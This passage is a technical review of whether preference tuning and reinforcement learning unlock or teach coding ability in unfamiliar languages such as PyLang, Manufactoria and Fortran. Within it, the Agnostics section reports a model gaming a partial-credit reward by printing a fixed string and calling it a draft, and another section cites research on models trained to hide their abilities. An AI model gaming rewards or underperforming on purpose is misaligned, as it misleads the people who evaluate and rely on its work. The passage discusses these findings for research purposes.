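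The pairs show that the low-probability explanation holds for part of the training set. A problem with four successes and four failures can supply at most 16 different pairs, so 4,400 pairs in PyLang would have to come from at least 275 problems on which the model wrote both passing and failing programs. However, the model had already trained on correct solutions to these problems, so it may succeed on them more often than on new ones.

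### Small differences

Out of 352 problems, the 8B model solved four more after DPO (a gain of 1.2 points) and ten more after GRPO (2.9 points). The 4B model solved one fewer after DPO and six more after GRPO.

A net gain of four problems wouldn't be statistically significant even if the model had solved four new ones and failed none it had solved before. A net gain of ten would be significant at the usual 5% level only if the model had failed at most five of the problems it had solved before. The paper doesn't report how many problems the model newly solved or newly failed, and it has no error bars or repeated training runs. The study reports the best of several checkpoints, which tends to make small gains look larger.

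The 4B model's gain from DPO in Python is more convincing. The net gain was 26 problems, which would still be significant if a total of 150 problems had switched between solved and unsolved.

GRPO improved the 8B model equally in Python and PyLang, although the paper states that both methods improved Python more. The percentages imply that the model solved ten more problems in each language, so it was 66 problems behind in PyLang both before and after GRPO. The published gaps of 18.8 and 18.7 points differ only because of rounding. The asymmetry that needs explaining is therefore mainly in the 4B model and in DPO.

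The 8B model's net gain of ten solved problems in PyLang came entirely from Codeforces problems, the type it had practiced. It solved 54 of the 101 MBPP tasks after fine-tuning, and the same number after DPO and after GRPO. The number of answers with syntax errors fell from about 15 to nine under GRPO, so some of the gain may simply come from programs that now ran.

There is no clear sign that partial credit taught the models to collect it instead of writing correct programs. On Codeforces problems, GRPO raised the 8B model's share of tests passed from 42.3% to 48.5% and also increased the number of problems it solved. The 4B model's share of tests passed fell from 44.2% to 43.6%, but it solved four more problems. If the models had learned to collect partial credit, the share of tests passed would more likely have risen while the number of problems solved fell.

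The Python results also give an idea of how much improvement to expect. The fine-tuned 8B model failed 150 Python problems. DPO reduced this by 16, or about 11%, and GRPO reduced it by 7%. In PyLang, the model failed 216 problems, which DPO reduced by 2% and GRPO by 5%. Many Python failures probably come from choosing a wrong method, which more weight on familiar programs wouldn't fix. Still, because this training has only a modest effect even in Python, which the model knows well, its modest effect in PyLang is weak evidence about why the model fails there.

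The most important missing result is pass@k, which Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues don't report for any of the tuned models, before or after preference tuning. Without it, the published scores fit two different cases. If the fine-tuned 8B model could solve 42% of the PyLang problems within 100 attempts, GRPO's 41.5% would be close to the most that moving probability among existing programs could achieve, and missing ability would be a good explanation for most of the remaining failures. If the model could solve 75% within 100 attempts, GRPO would have left most of the available improvement unused.

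The weak result may also come from too little training. Over four passes, GRPO makes 32 attempts at each training problem. If p stayed at 1%, 28% of problems would have at least one success, and if p stayed at 0.1%, only 3% would. The researchers also report only one learning rate and one value of β for each method. The same settings helped in Python, so the training had some effect there, but rarer successes may need longer training or larger groups. GRPO can work in rare languages. In *From Reasoning to Code*, Pennino, Raimondi and colleagues (2025) used it to improve small Qwen coding models in Prolog and Lisp.

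### How DPO can make good programs less likely

DPO itself could hide an ability, because it can make the preferred output less likely even as training reduces the loss and widens the margin over the rejected output. Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024).

Preference tuning can lower the probability of the preferred answer even in very simple settings. When Llama 3 8B was trained on a single prompt to prefer the one-word answer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to as low as 3%, averaged over ten runs with different prompts. This kind of shift is often harmless, because other spellings such as "yes" can gain the lost probability. But when the small model OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1%, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. In a more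 realistic experiment, training Llama 3 8B Instruct to prefer refusing unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate on a safety benchmark from 74.4% to 33.4%.

The same distinction matters for code, because p is the total probability of all correct programs. If DPO moves probability from one passing program to a version with different variable names, p stays the same, but if the probability moves to a failing program, p falls. A drop in the probability of the preferred programs is therefore a warning sign, and we can tell whether it did any harm only by testing new attempts from the tuned model.

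*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example with three possible programs. The starting model gives them probabilities of 30%, 20% and 50%, and the training data contain one pair, in which the first program is preferred to the second. A model that gives them 20%, 0% and 80% has a DPO loss of zero. If only the first program is correct, the probability of correct code, p, has fallen from 30% to 20% even though training fully met its objective. Training the model to imitate the first program would instead have pushed p toward 100%.

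In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) construct a more extreme case, in which an output that the starting model never produces ends up with a probability of 90%. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) has a similar example in which DPO can favor a much worse answer that never appeared in the training data, even though the model generated all of that data.

### Where the probability goes

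Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, explain part of this with what they call the squeezing effect. When training lowers the probability of an output, most of the lost probability goes to whichever output was already the most likely.

Suppose a model gives 70% probability to a common wrong program, 20% to a correct one and 10% to another wrong one, and calculates these probabilities from one adjustable score per program. A large update that trains against only the last program might reduce its probability from 10% to 0.5%. The same update would raise the common wrong program from 70% to 90% and cut the correct one from 20% to 9.5%, even though the update did not target the correct program.

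DPO also pushes up the preferred program's probability, which partly offsets this. In a model with one independent score per program, the two pushes together would make the preferred program more likely. Real models share their weights across programs, so pushing down one program's probability can also lower the probability of others with similar internal representations. The effect is worse when the rejected output was unlikely to begin with, and Ren and Sutherland also found it worse after longer fine-tuning.

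Pythia and Qwen1.5 models showed the effect when trained on preferences about chat responses. The preferred responses, the rejected ones and rephrased versions of both all became less likely during DPO, but the log-probability of the text made from the model's most likely token at each position rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes. Training made the outputs the model already favored more likely, whether or not they were good.

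A PyLang model makes many mistakes carried over from other languages. If its most likely next token at some point starts a two-dimensional array lookup, which PyLang doesn't support, the squeezing effect could make that mistake more likely. Comparing the probabilities of the passing programs before and after DPO would give direct evidence, but the PyLang study doesn't report them.

### How much this affects code

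Yin and colleagues looked for the effect in code. They trained DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on 2,500 examples and measured the probabilities of 500 sets of programs every 100 updates. Under DPO, the correct programs became less likely, even when the model had first learned to imitate them.

They then compared six models with up to 7 billion parameters on 500 programming problems. Adding DPO after fine-tuning lowered pass@5 in five of the models and left it unchanged in the sixth. Most of the drops were small. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B fell from 27.0% to 25.8%, a difference of six problems. The largest drop was in Llama 3.2 1B, from 6.2% to 3.8%. DPO without fine-tuning improved five of the six models, but fine-tuning alone did better than DPO alone in every case.

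DPO did much worse in Xu and colleagues' experiments on CodeContests, the benchmark Brown and colleagues used for repeated sampling, where it reduced the pass rate to zero. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older reinforcement learning method, improved the model using feedback from the same tests. Someone who had tried only DPO might have concluded that the model couldn't do the task.

The PyLang experiment probably avoided the worst of these problems because its pairs came from the model being trained. Yin and colleagues used programs from human programmers and larger models. *Aligning CodeLLMs with Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) compared the two sources with about 3,000 pairs. Pairs from the model itself gave a higher pass@1 in all eight comparisons, by 0.5 to 3.7 percentage points. A program the model has just written is also unlikely to be one of the very improbable outputs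 that cause the most squeezing.

One feature of PyLang could make displacement worse. Razin and colleagues found that displacement comes mainly from pairs whose two outputs are similar in the model's internal representation. They measure this similarity with the CHES score. For each output, they add up the model's internal vectors over all the tokens. The score is the dot product of the two totals minus the squared length of the preferred output's total. If the totals are (3, 0) for the preferred output and (0, 3) for the rejected one, the score is 0 − 9 = −9. If they are (3, 0) and (3, 1), the score is 9 − 9 = 0. The higher score means that the second pair is more similar and more likely to cause displacement.

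Two PyLang programs for the same problem often share dozens of lines for reading input and may differ only in whether a loop advances its counter. This similarity is only a weak reason to worry about displacement, because Razin and colleagues found that simpler measures, such as how many tokens two outputs share, didn't predict it well. Assessing the risk would require calculating the score for the PyLang pairs.

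The results are weak evidence that DPO has particular difficulty with PyLang programs. At both model sizes, GRPO solved more PyLang problems than DPO (by seven and six), while DPO solved more Python problems (by four and six). These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

### Possible repairs

Razin and colleagues removed the pairs with the highest CHES scores before training. In their refusal experiments, this prevented the harmful shift more effectively than adding an imitation term to the loss. The same filtering would be easy to try with PyLang, but removing the most similar pairs might remove the most informative ones, because a pair that differs in a single line shows exactly which line matters.

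Yin and colleagues combine DPO with imitation in a method called adaptive preference optimization (APO):

loss = α × DPO loss + (1 − α) × imitation loss

Here α is the geometric average probability per token that the model gives the preferred program. The loss is mostly imitation while that program is unlikely and shifts toward DPO as it becomes more likely. In their experiments, APO raised the probability of correct programs and matched or beat the other training strategies. However, APO might change little for PyLang, because the fine-tuned 8B model gave its own programs an average probability of about 91% per token, so the loss would be about 91% DPO from the start.

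Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to fine-tune the model on both the preferred and the rejected outputs before running DPO, so that the rejected outputs are no longer improbable when DPO lowers their probability. After four passes of DPO, the resulting chat responses were judged better than those from the ordinary procedure 69% of the time with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% of the time with Claude. This step is less necessary for PyLang, because the model itself generated the rejected programs.

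A more recent remedy changes the optimizer, the procedure that uses the loss to update the weights. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the squeezing effect to directions in which the loss curves sharply, where lowering an output's probability has an outsized effect. Sharpness-aware minimization looks for weights where the loss stays low even if they shift slightly, and the study's theory predicts that this weakens the squeezing effect.

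### A more decisive experiment

A better test would measure p on each problem before preference tuning. Drawing 1,000 attempts at each of the 352 test problems from the fine-tuned model would separate the problems it solves 20% of the time from those it solves 1% of the time or never. Each problem would need more tests, because incorrect code could otherwise pass by chance and make a problem the model never solves look solvable.

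The researchers would also need more attempts when collecting pairs. Eight attempts at each of 2,250 problems produce 18,000 programs, and a problem with a p of 1% has an 8% chance of yielding a pair. With 300 attempts per problem, that chance would rise to 95%, but the total would rise to 675,000 programs. They could avoid much of this extra generation by stopping at each problem once they had a few successes and failures.

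They could then train three copies of the model, one with DPO, one with GRPO, and one by imitating only the passing programs. The third copy would get no training signal against failing programs. If it improved and the DPO copy didn't, the problem would be DPO. Recording the probability of the passing programs during training would show whether displacement had occurred, and sampling new attempts would show whether it had reduced p.

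The experiment also needs a case where the model is known to have the ability. Greenblatt and colleagues created such cases by training models to hide what they could do. For PyLang, researchers could take problems that a model solves reliably, train it to write failing programs on 99% of attempts, and then apply the same preference tuning. If the tuning couldn't raise p from 1% back to its old level, then a failure to raise p on ordinary PyLang problems would be weak evidence that the model lacked the ability.

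The low-probability explanation predicts that problems the model had a 1% to 30% chance of solving per attempt before tuning should improve greatly, including test problems that supplied no preference pairs. Problems with no success in 1,000 attempts might also improve if they need only routines that the model already gets right elsewhere. If they stayed at zero while the others improved, the number of problems in each group would show how much of the PyLang gap comes from low probability and how much from something that can't be fixed by making programs the model can already write more likely.

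## Reinforcement learning when correct programs are rare or never sampled

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can do more than make a model produce its existing solutions more often. If it can't, every problem a model solves only after training is one where it previously gave correct code too little probability. Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics and Python problems, where software can check each answer.

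### Starting models that catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the starting models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. With 128 attempts per problem, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the Minerva mathematics problems than its trained version did. The same pattern appeared on standard coding benchmarks, but the paper did not test unfamiliar languages. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, but adds no new ones and loses some of the old.

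Training can raise a model's score with one attempt but lower its score with many if it helps on some problems at the expense of others. Wang and colleagues explain the crossing curves this way. Suppose a model starts with a 5% chance of solving each of two problems, and training raises the chance to 60% on one and lowers it to 0.01% on the other. The average score with one attempt rises from 5% to 30%, but with 100 attempts it falls from 99% to about 50%.

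When the starting models succeed only after many attempts, they don't seem to be guessing luckily. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to 25 grade-school problems that a starting model solved on fewer than 5% of attempts. For 24 of the problems, at least one correct answer had valid reasoning. Even random tokens would eventually produce a correct answer, so their argument depends on the starting models succeeding within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which are practical to run.

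*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) similarly argues from theory that training mostly shifts probability among solutions the model already samples, unless something outside the model helps it explore.

### Gains that an average can hide

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues against using pass@256 as evidence that a model has learned nothing new. Too much training lowers pass@256 whether or not the model has also learned to solve new problems. When the study tracked individual problems, the trained model could solve some that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it no longer solved some that the starting model had. If a model learns to solve ten new problems but stops solving twelve others, its pass@256 falls.

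The study also trained a version that learned only from problems with no success in eight attempts, and its pass@256 rose above the starting model's. Learning only from problems with more successes could lower pass@256. Basic GRPO gets no training signal when all eight attempts fail, so either later attempts at these problems sometimes succeeded or the training used failures in some other way. Eight failures are too few to show that the model could not solve a problem.

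A cleaner test would use only problems that the starting model never solves, in a language it has never seen.

### A puzzle language with no successes

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) built such a test in *RL Grokking Recipe* as part of DELTA, a collection of generated programming problems. The test is based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the colored tape they carry. They turned the game into a small text language. A "puller" removes the color at the front of the tape and sends the robot to a different part of the factory depending on that color. A "painter" adds a color to the end. Solutions to the original game existed only as images, so no model could have learned the text version from them.

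This program accepts any red-and-blue tape on which a red directly follows a blue:

```
START start:
    NEXT s0
PULLER_RB s0:
    [R] s0
    [B] s1
PULLER_RB s1:
    [B] s1
    [R] end
END end
```

The robot stays at `s0` until the puller removes a blue, then moves to `s1`. Another blue keeps it there, and a red sends it to the exit. If the tape runs out first, the program specifies no next step for the robot, and the factory rejects it.

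The main experiment used a family of problems called HAS, with 742 for training and 100 for testing. Each requires a factory that accepts tapes containing a particular sequence, such as BRRR. The prompt explains the whole language and includes an example. The starting model, Qwen3 4B Instruct, solved none of the problems in 128 attempts each. That makes at least 12,800 failures across the 100 test problems, so the model's average p was probably below 0.023%.

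When asked to find the sequence BRRR, the model made two kinds of mistake in one program. The factory it wrote stops at the first color that doesn't match, so it would reject RBRRR, which contains the sequence. The program also leaves out the keyword `PULLER_RB`. However, the model's explanation correctly proposes a finite state machine, which tracks how much of the sequence has been matched so far. Before training, then, the model had the right general idea but failed to turn it into a working factory.

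### Three ways to reward the attempts

In each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 48 problems, 768 in all. Sun and colleagues tried three rewards:

| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Pass-or-fail: 1 if a program passes every test, otherwise 0 | No progress |
| Partial credit: the share of tests passed | Levels off after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test |
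| Partial credit, then pass-or-fail | Under 1% of programs pass for about 450 steps, then the share jumps to nearly 100% |

Pass-or-fail rewards give GRPO no training signal when all 16 sampled programs fail, because every program gets the same reward. If the chance of sampling a correct program were one in 100,000, one would appear about once in 130 training steps, which is too rare to have much effect.

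Partial credit lets the model learn from failed attempts, but near misses can outweigh a success. Suppose one of 16 attempts passes all the tests, five pass 90% of them, and ten pass half. GRPO gives the correct program an advantage of +1.69 and each near miss +1.20, so the five near misses have a total advantage more than three times that of the correct program. This is probably why improvement from partial credit alone levels off.

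With pass-or-fail rewards, the correct program in the same group would get +3.87 and each of the others −0.26. Switching to these rewards therefore directs training toward complete solutions, but it works only if some attempts succeed. Training with partial credit first makes that more likely. Even if p reaches only 0.01%, a success should appear about once every 13 steps.

The long flat period and sudden jump may occur because p rises faster as it grows. While p is small, the number of successes per step is proportional to p, and each success raises p by an amount roughly proportional to p. Under these assumptions, going from 0.01% to 0.02% takes 100 times as long as going from 1% to 2%, so a chart of p would look flat for most of the training and then rise sharply.

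Sun and colleagues call the jump "grokking", meaning sudden improvement after a long plateau, and describe it as the moment when the model discovers the key strategy. But the model may have written its first correct program hundreds of steps earlier, and the jump could just be the point where correct programs became common enough to see on the chart.

Nemotron-14B, a model from a different family, behaved the same way when trained on the HAS problems. The Qwen model also did so on REGEX, a set of problems that require tapes matching a more complex pattern, but its performance there collapsed when training continued for too long.

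### What 128 failures can and can't show

The trained model solved every HAS test problem, although nobody had shown it a correct HAS program. The starting model's 128 failures per problem were therefore not a permanent limit. They measured its success rate with one prompt, and gave little evidence of how far training could raise that rate.

This doesn't mean the low-probability explanation was right from the start, because with a limit of 128 attempts, the starting model lacked the ability and the trained model had it. Training gave the model no code to copy, but the test results showed which programs were closer to working. The training was elicitation if "the ability" means the idea of a finite state machine, which the model already had, and teaching if it means the skill of building one in Manufactoria, which the model acquired through practice.

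The method failed on a harder family of problems called PREPEND, where partial credit rose slightly and then stalled, and no program ever passed every test. One of these problems requires a factory that puts BR at the beginning of a tape, although painters can only add colors to the end. One solution is to paint a yellow marker, then BR, and then move the original colors from the front to the back until the marker reaches the front. Partial credit does little to help a model that never tries anything similar.

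Practice on related problems can replace partial credit. The researchers first trained the model on basic families, then on either REGEX or COMPR, and finally on HAS. In COMPR, the model must treat the colors as binary digits and compare numbers. REGEX and COMPR were about equally difficult, but only REGEX led to near-complete success on HAS, probably because REGEX and HAS both involve finding patterns. Whether a model can learn to solve a problem can therefore depend on what it practiced just before.

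### Why PyLang may have gained so little

Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues also used GRPO with partial credit, but this raised the number of PyLang problems solved by only six to ten out of 352. The two experiments differ in several ways, any of which could explain the different results.

The HAS problems all have nearly the same solution. A model that learns to find BRRR needs only small changes to find RYY, so each success helps with every other problem. PyLang problems share routines for reading input and sorting but otherwise require many different methods, so a success on one may help little with the next.

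Training on HAS was also much longer. The flat period alone took about 466 attempts per training problem, compared with 32 in the entire PyLang run. If the Manufactoria experiment had stopped after 32 attempts per problem, it would have shown no improvement in complete solutions. The PyLang run used a learning rate four times as high, but that is unlikely to make up for so few attempts.

The PyLang experiments used partial credit throughout, and in Manufactoria, training on partial credit alone levelled off. This explains the PyLang results less well than it seems to, because the fine-tuned PyLang models already solved more than a third of the test problems and so had many complete solutions to learn from.

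The tests may have been too coarse. PyLang's test set has about two test cases per problem, and if the training problems had equally few, an attempt could usually score only 0, 0.5 or 1. Many small improvements, such as fixing one of three bugs, would then leave the score unchanged.

Finally, the PyLang training penalized the model for moving away from its starting point, while the Manufactoria training didn't. Pennino and colleagues also got their best Prolog results after removing this penalty.

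Researchers could test several of these explanations by training a model on a single family of PyLang problems, such as "print the kth largest number", and then on a varied set of the same size. If the model improved sharply on the single family but not on the varied set, the number of attempts and the form of the reward couldn't be the main reasons.

Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning probably didn't limit the PyLang results. *Selective Left-Shift* (2026) found that models learning Ballerina, a language for network services, needed fine-tuning first. Without it, they used up their training budget rediscovering basic syntax. But this may depend on the language. Pennino and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters that hadn't worked at all in Prolog. After 500 steps of GRPO, it solved 20% of a set of general programming tasks within four attempts. The Manufactoria model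 also had no fine-tuning on the language, but Manufactoria's grammar fits in a prompt.

### One set of problems in five languages

*Agnostics* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues, 2025) applied reinforcement learning to Lua, Julia, R, OCaml and Fortran. Tests for a programming task usually call a function in one particular language, so researchers have to translate them for every new language. *Agnostics* avoids this by having each program read and print text, then comparing the printed output with the correct answer. A short configuration file specifies how to run programs in each language.

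They trained a separate copy of each model for each language, on 5,369 Codeforces problems with 32 attempts at each. The reward was pass-or-fail. The table shows pass@1 on 499 separate contest problems:

| Language | Qwen3 4B before | Qwen3 4B after | Qwen3 8B before | Qwen3 8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lua | 11% | 23% | 11% | 25% |
| Julia | 10% | 22% | 9% | 25% |
| R | 10% | 15% | 9% | 19% |
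| OCaml | 1% | 7% | 0% | 7% |
| Fortran | 0% | 15% | 0% | 17% |

The Fortran results are especially useful because Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also measured how often the starting 4B model succeeded. They sampled about 172,000 attempts from it, the same number the model made during training. Of these, 158 (0.09%) passed, compared with 11,400 (6.64%) during training.

Although the score rounded to zero, 0.09% of attempts succeeded. With 128 attempts per training step, that gave about one correct program every eight or nine steps, which was enough for the model to start learning without partial credit. Two smaller models, Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B, didn't improve, perhaps because the problems were too hard for them.

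The low-probability explanation fits the few problems where the starting model succeeded. But the 158 successes came from at most 158 problems, so the starting model had no success on at least 97% of the training problems. The trained model may have solved many more by applying what it learned about Fortran from those few. To separate the explanations, researchers would need the starting model's p on each test problem, which the study doesn't report.

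For OCaml and Fortran, the researchers showed faulty programs to OpenAI's o3 and asked for advice on using the language correctly. They included this advice in the training prompts but not in the final test. The Fortran advice covers, for example, how to declare strings and when division drops the remainder. Some of the improvement could therefore also come from facts that o3 supplied and the model learned to use without seeing them in the prompt. Testing the starting model with the same advice would show how much the advice helps without training.

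The change in OCaml errors after training suggests that the model had a better command of the language. Claude Sonnet 4 labeled the bugs in a sample of programs. The share with syntax errors fell from 55% to 35%, and the share that misused built-in functions fell from 60% to 32%. Training could have caused these drops by making the model's existing knowledge more reliable or by teaching it rules it hadn't known.

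Partial credit lowered scores in one experiment, where Lua programs earned a reward of 0.2 if they ran without an error but printed a wrong answer. The model learned to print a fixed string, such as "0", while calling its answer a draft. On held-out Codeforces problems, two models trained this way scored 13% and 16%, compared with 25% for a model trained with a pass-or-fail reward. The Manufactoria reward was harder to exploit because it depended on how many tests a program passed, and it served only as a warm-up.

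Fine-tuning the 4B model on a stronger model's solutions worked less well than reinforcement learning. The researchers trained it on 1,987 Fortran solutions written by Claude Sonnet 4, and it scored only 3%, compared with 15% after reinforcement learning and 12% for Sonnet itself. This differs from the results of Yue and colleagues, who found that imitating a stronger model can extend what a model solves while reinforcement learning doesn't. The difference may be due to the teacher, since Sonnet failed most problems of this kind and the researchers seem to have kept almost all of its answers, right or wrong.

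Training on Lua also lowered the 4B model's score in R from 10% to 3%, although the paper says that learning one language doesn't lower performance in others.

### Replacing 4% of the tokens

If reinforcement learning only strengthens what a model already favors, much of the gain should be possible without training. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, using 120 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. They compared Qwen3 4B Base, which had a pass@1 of 10.0%, with a copy trained by GRPO, which had a pass@1 of 19.3%.

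The first method tried was power sampling, which raises the probability of every whole response to a power (here, 4) and rescales the results to sum to 1. A response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. Lowering the temperature is similar but works one token at a time, without accounting for how likely the rest of the response will be. There are too many possible responses to list, so the software approximates the new distribution by repeatedly rewriting parts of a draft.

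On MATH-500, a set of easier problems, power sampling raised the 4B model's pass@1 from 71.1% to 73.5%, while the trained model scored 84.4%. On AIME 2024, power sampling scored 9.6%, compared with 10.0% for ordinary sampling and 16.7% for always choosing the most likely token. On AIME 2025, it beat ordinary sampling by four points but scored about the same as always choosing the most likely token.

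One reason may be that the starting model often prefers a wrong solution on hard problems. If a wrong response has a probability of 3% and a correct one 1%, power sampling makes the wrong response 81 times as likely as the correct one, instead of 3 times. Reinforcement learning can make the correct response more likely than the wrong one because it checks the answers. When power sampling fails, this is therefore evidence that the starting model didn't favor the correct solutions, but it may still have been able to produce them. The sampling procedure may also be at fault, since the share of AIME responses without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%.

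The other experiment generated programs with the starting model but took some tokens from the trained model. At each position, the software compared the two models' most likely next tokens. If they matched, it sampled from the starting model as usual. If they differed, it used the trained model's most likely token. They differed at about 4% of positions, and pass@1 rose to 18.4%, a rise equal to 90.5% of the gain from training (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%).

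The starting model wrote 96% of the tokens, but this is weaker evidence that it already had the ability than it first seems. Responses were around 6,200 tokens long, so the trained model chose about 250 tokens in each, and a few of these can change how the rest of the solution goes. The combined responses were also almost twice as long as the starting model's own.

The trained model usually begins with "Alright", and forcing the starting model to begin that way raised its pass@1 to 13.2%, which is 35% of the gain from training. One word probably can't teach the model any mathematics, so this part of the gain looks like elicitation.

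The later replacements added another 5.2 points, and simple rules couldn't reproduce their effect. The trained model often writes "Wait" before checking a step, but forcing the starting model to write "Wait" at certain points cut its pass@1 to 4.5%. In a sample of successful responses, about three quarters of the replacements that changed the text were ordinary rewordings. Using the starting model's most likely token at the points of disagreement also recovered much less of the gain than using the trained model's choice.

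So the starting model could carry out most of the steps but often failed to choose the right next one. Whether that counts as having the ability depends on how likely it was to make the important choices by itself. If a solution depends on only a few such choices, repeated sampling could find it. If it depends on 50, and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, p is less than one in a trillion trillion. The experiment doesn't show how many of the 250 replacements matter.

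The results also weaken the argument from pass@k. With 256 attempts, the starting model solved 61.6% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, which fits the pattern Yue and colleagues found. The combination solved 67.5%, a statistically significant lead over the trained model, though its lead over the starting model could be due to chance. Training had taught the trained model useful choices that its own pass@256 didn't reflect, perhaps because its attempts had become too similar. Zhang and colleagues stress that the combination is a new system, so its successes don't prove that training created solutions the starting model could never find.

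*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that reinforcement learning changed which answers a model produced without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors. This is another reason for caution about claiming that reinforcement learning creates new abilities, although the result covers only one kind of representation.

A similar replacement experiment in PyLang could pair an original Qwen3 model with its fine-tuned copy. If replacing a few of the original model's tokens, such as `for` with `while`, recovered most of the gain from fine-tuning, the original model's main problem would be habits from other languages. If the fine-tuned copy had to write the whole routine for reading numbers, fine-tuning probably taught the model something it couldn't do before.

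### A few worked solutions, or practice on separate skills

Another way to make progress on problems a model never solves is to train it on a few solutions from a stronger model. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used up to 256 attempts per problem to find mathematics problems near the limit of what each model could solve. In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned the model on a stronger model's solutions to 20 of these problems, then applied GRPO to a larger set.

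Averaged over five models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points from the starting models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The models learned partly from the worked solutions, but those 60 solutions are unlikely to contain methods for all the newly solved problems. A company with an in-house language could try the same approach by having its programmers solve the 20 problems that the model only just fails.

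Practicing skills separately can also help a model solve tasks that combine them. Wang and colleagues found this with chains of algebraic operations. Sun and colleagues found it in Python, where they trained Qwen3 4B to simulate bouncing objects, with separate exercises for features such as gravity, moving containers and rotating containers. The model had solved almost no problems that combined two features before training, but it solved 60% to 70% of them afterward, although it had practiced the features only separately.

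This is encouraging for PyLang, where a program may need to read numbers, store a table as one long list and sort it. Training on each routine separately could make complete programs appear often enough to reward. But such training can damage skills a model already has. When Wang and colleagues trained Llama and Gemma models on single operations, the models got better at most operations but noticeably worse at some they had previously done well. A program that needs one of those weakened operations would then become less likely, even if the average score went up.

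## Better instructions, code snippets and tools

Changing the prompt, or letting the model run code before it answers, can improve its results in an unfamiliar language and takes less compute than retraining it. Because the weights stay the same, any improvement must come from what the model could already do or from new information in the prompt or the code's output.

### Rules and snippets for PyLang

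Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues tried four prompts for PyLang on Claude Sonnet 4.5. All four included the interpreter's source code, which fully defines how the language behaves.

| Prompt | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Interpreter source only | 16.5% |
| With rules | 37.4% |
| With code snippets | 40.3% |
| With rules and snippets | 58.0% |
| Python, for comparison | 87.5% |

One rule was to write no comments, because PyLang doesn't have them. The other was to copy `arr[i]` to a temporary variable and index that, because double indexing such as `arr[i][j]` doesn't work. The snippets, which were longer than the rules, split the input into lines, split a line into words, turn a string of digits into a number and append a value to an array.

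Both rules follow from the interpreter's source, so in principle the model could have worked them out from the shortest prompt. The 21-point gain is therefore good evidence that Sonnet 4.5 could already solve many of these problems and failed because of habits from other languages. It is less clear which habit mattered. The researchers credit the indexing rule, but their printed prompt also forbids comments, and a single comment breaks a PyLang program.

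The results with snippets are harder to interpret. Providing them is close to the test suggested earlier, giving the model a finished routine for reading input, and that help was enough on about a quarter of the problems. To find out whether the model was unable to write the routine or just got it wrong too often, researchers could ask Sonnet 4.5 for the number-reading routine by itself several hundred times. If it were correct in half the attempts, the snippet mainly prevented slips, but if it were never correct, the snippet supplied something the model lacked.

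The two gains were 24 and 21 points separately and 41.5 points together, close to their sum of 45, so the rules and the snippets seem to have fixed mostly different problems.

According to the researchers, showing the model how to work within PyLang's limits helps far more than listing those limits. For Sonnet 4.5, the difference was only three points. The older Sonnet 4 fits the claim better. It solved 12.5% of the problems with the interpreter alone, 8.2% with the rules added and 46.6% with both rules and snippets. The drop from adding rules alone is 15 problems, and chance may explain some of it. The researchers don't report a result for Sonnet 4 with snippets alone.

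A fourth prompt for Sonnet 4 contained the rules, the snippets and an instruction to use `print` for output, and the score fell from 46.6% to 22.2%. The researchers suspect that the model then printed too much and spoiled the format of its answers. The instruction didn't remove any knowledge of PyLang, so missing ability can't explain the difference of 86 problems. Testing only the worse prompt would have underestimated the model's ability by about half.

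### Solved examples and error messages

In EsoLang-Bench, Sharma and Chopra added three solved examples to a prompt that already contained the language's documentation. Across five models and five languages, solved problems rose from 26 to 31 out of 2,000, a gain of 0.25 percentage points. The paper gives the average gain as 0.8 points, which doesn't match its table. GPT-5.4's improvement in Befunge-98, from two problems to seven, equals the whole net gain.

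Some of that improvement may not be real. Sharma and Chopra write that the examples didn't reveal solutions to the test problems, but the examples they list for Befunge-98 are "Print Hello World", "Sum Two Integers" and "Even Or Odd", all of which are in the benchmark. GPT-5.4 may therefore have copied up to three of its seven solutions. But in Brainfuck it solved only two problems, even though its prompt contained three solved ones. Either the researchers removed an example when they tested the model on the same problem, or the model failed to copy a program that was in its prompt.

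Models could also revise their programs up to five times. After each failed attempt, the model received the input, the expected output, its own output and any error message for all six tests. This produced the best scores in the study. GPT-5.4 solved nine problems in Befunge-98 and five in Brainfuck, compared with seven and three in the eight independent attempts described earlier. Differences of two problems could easily be chance, and the two experiments used different temperatures. The feedback also included the tests used for scoring, so a program could in principle pass by printing stored answers.

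Adding a second model as a critic to comment on the errors didn't help. With the critic, GPT-5.4 solved eight problems in Befunge-98 and three in Brainfuck. It still solved none in Whitespace and none above the Easy tier in any language.

### The same problems with an editor and an interpreter

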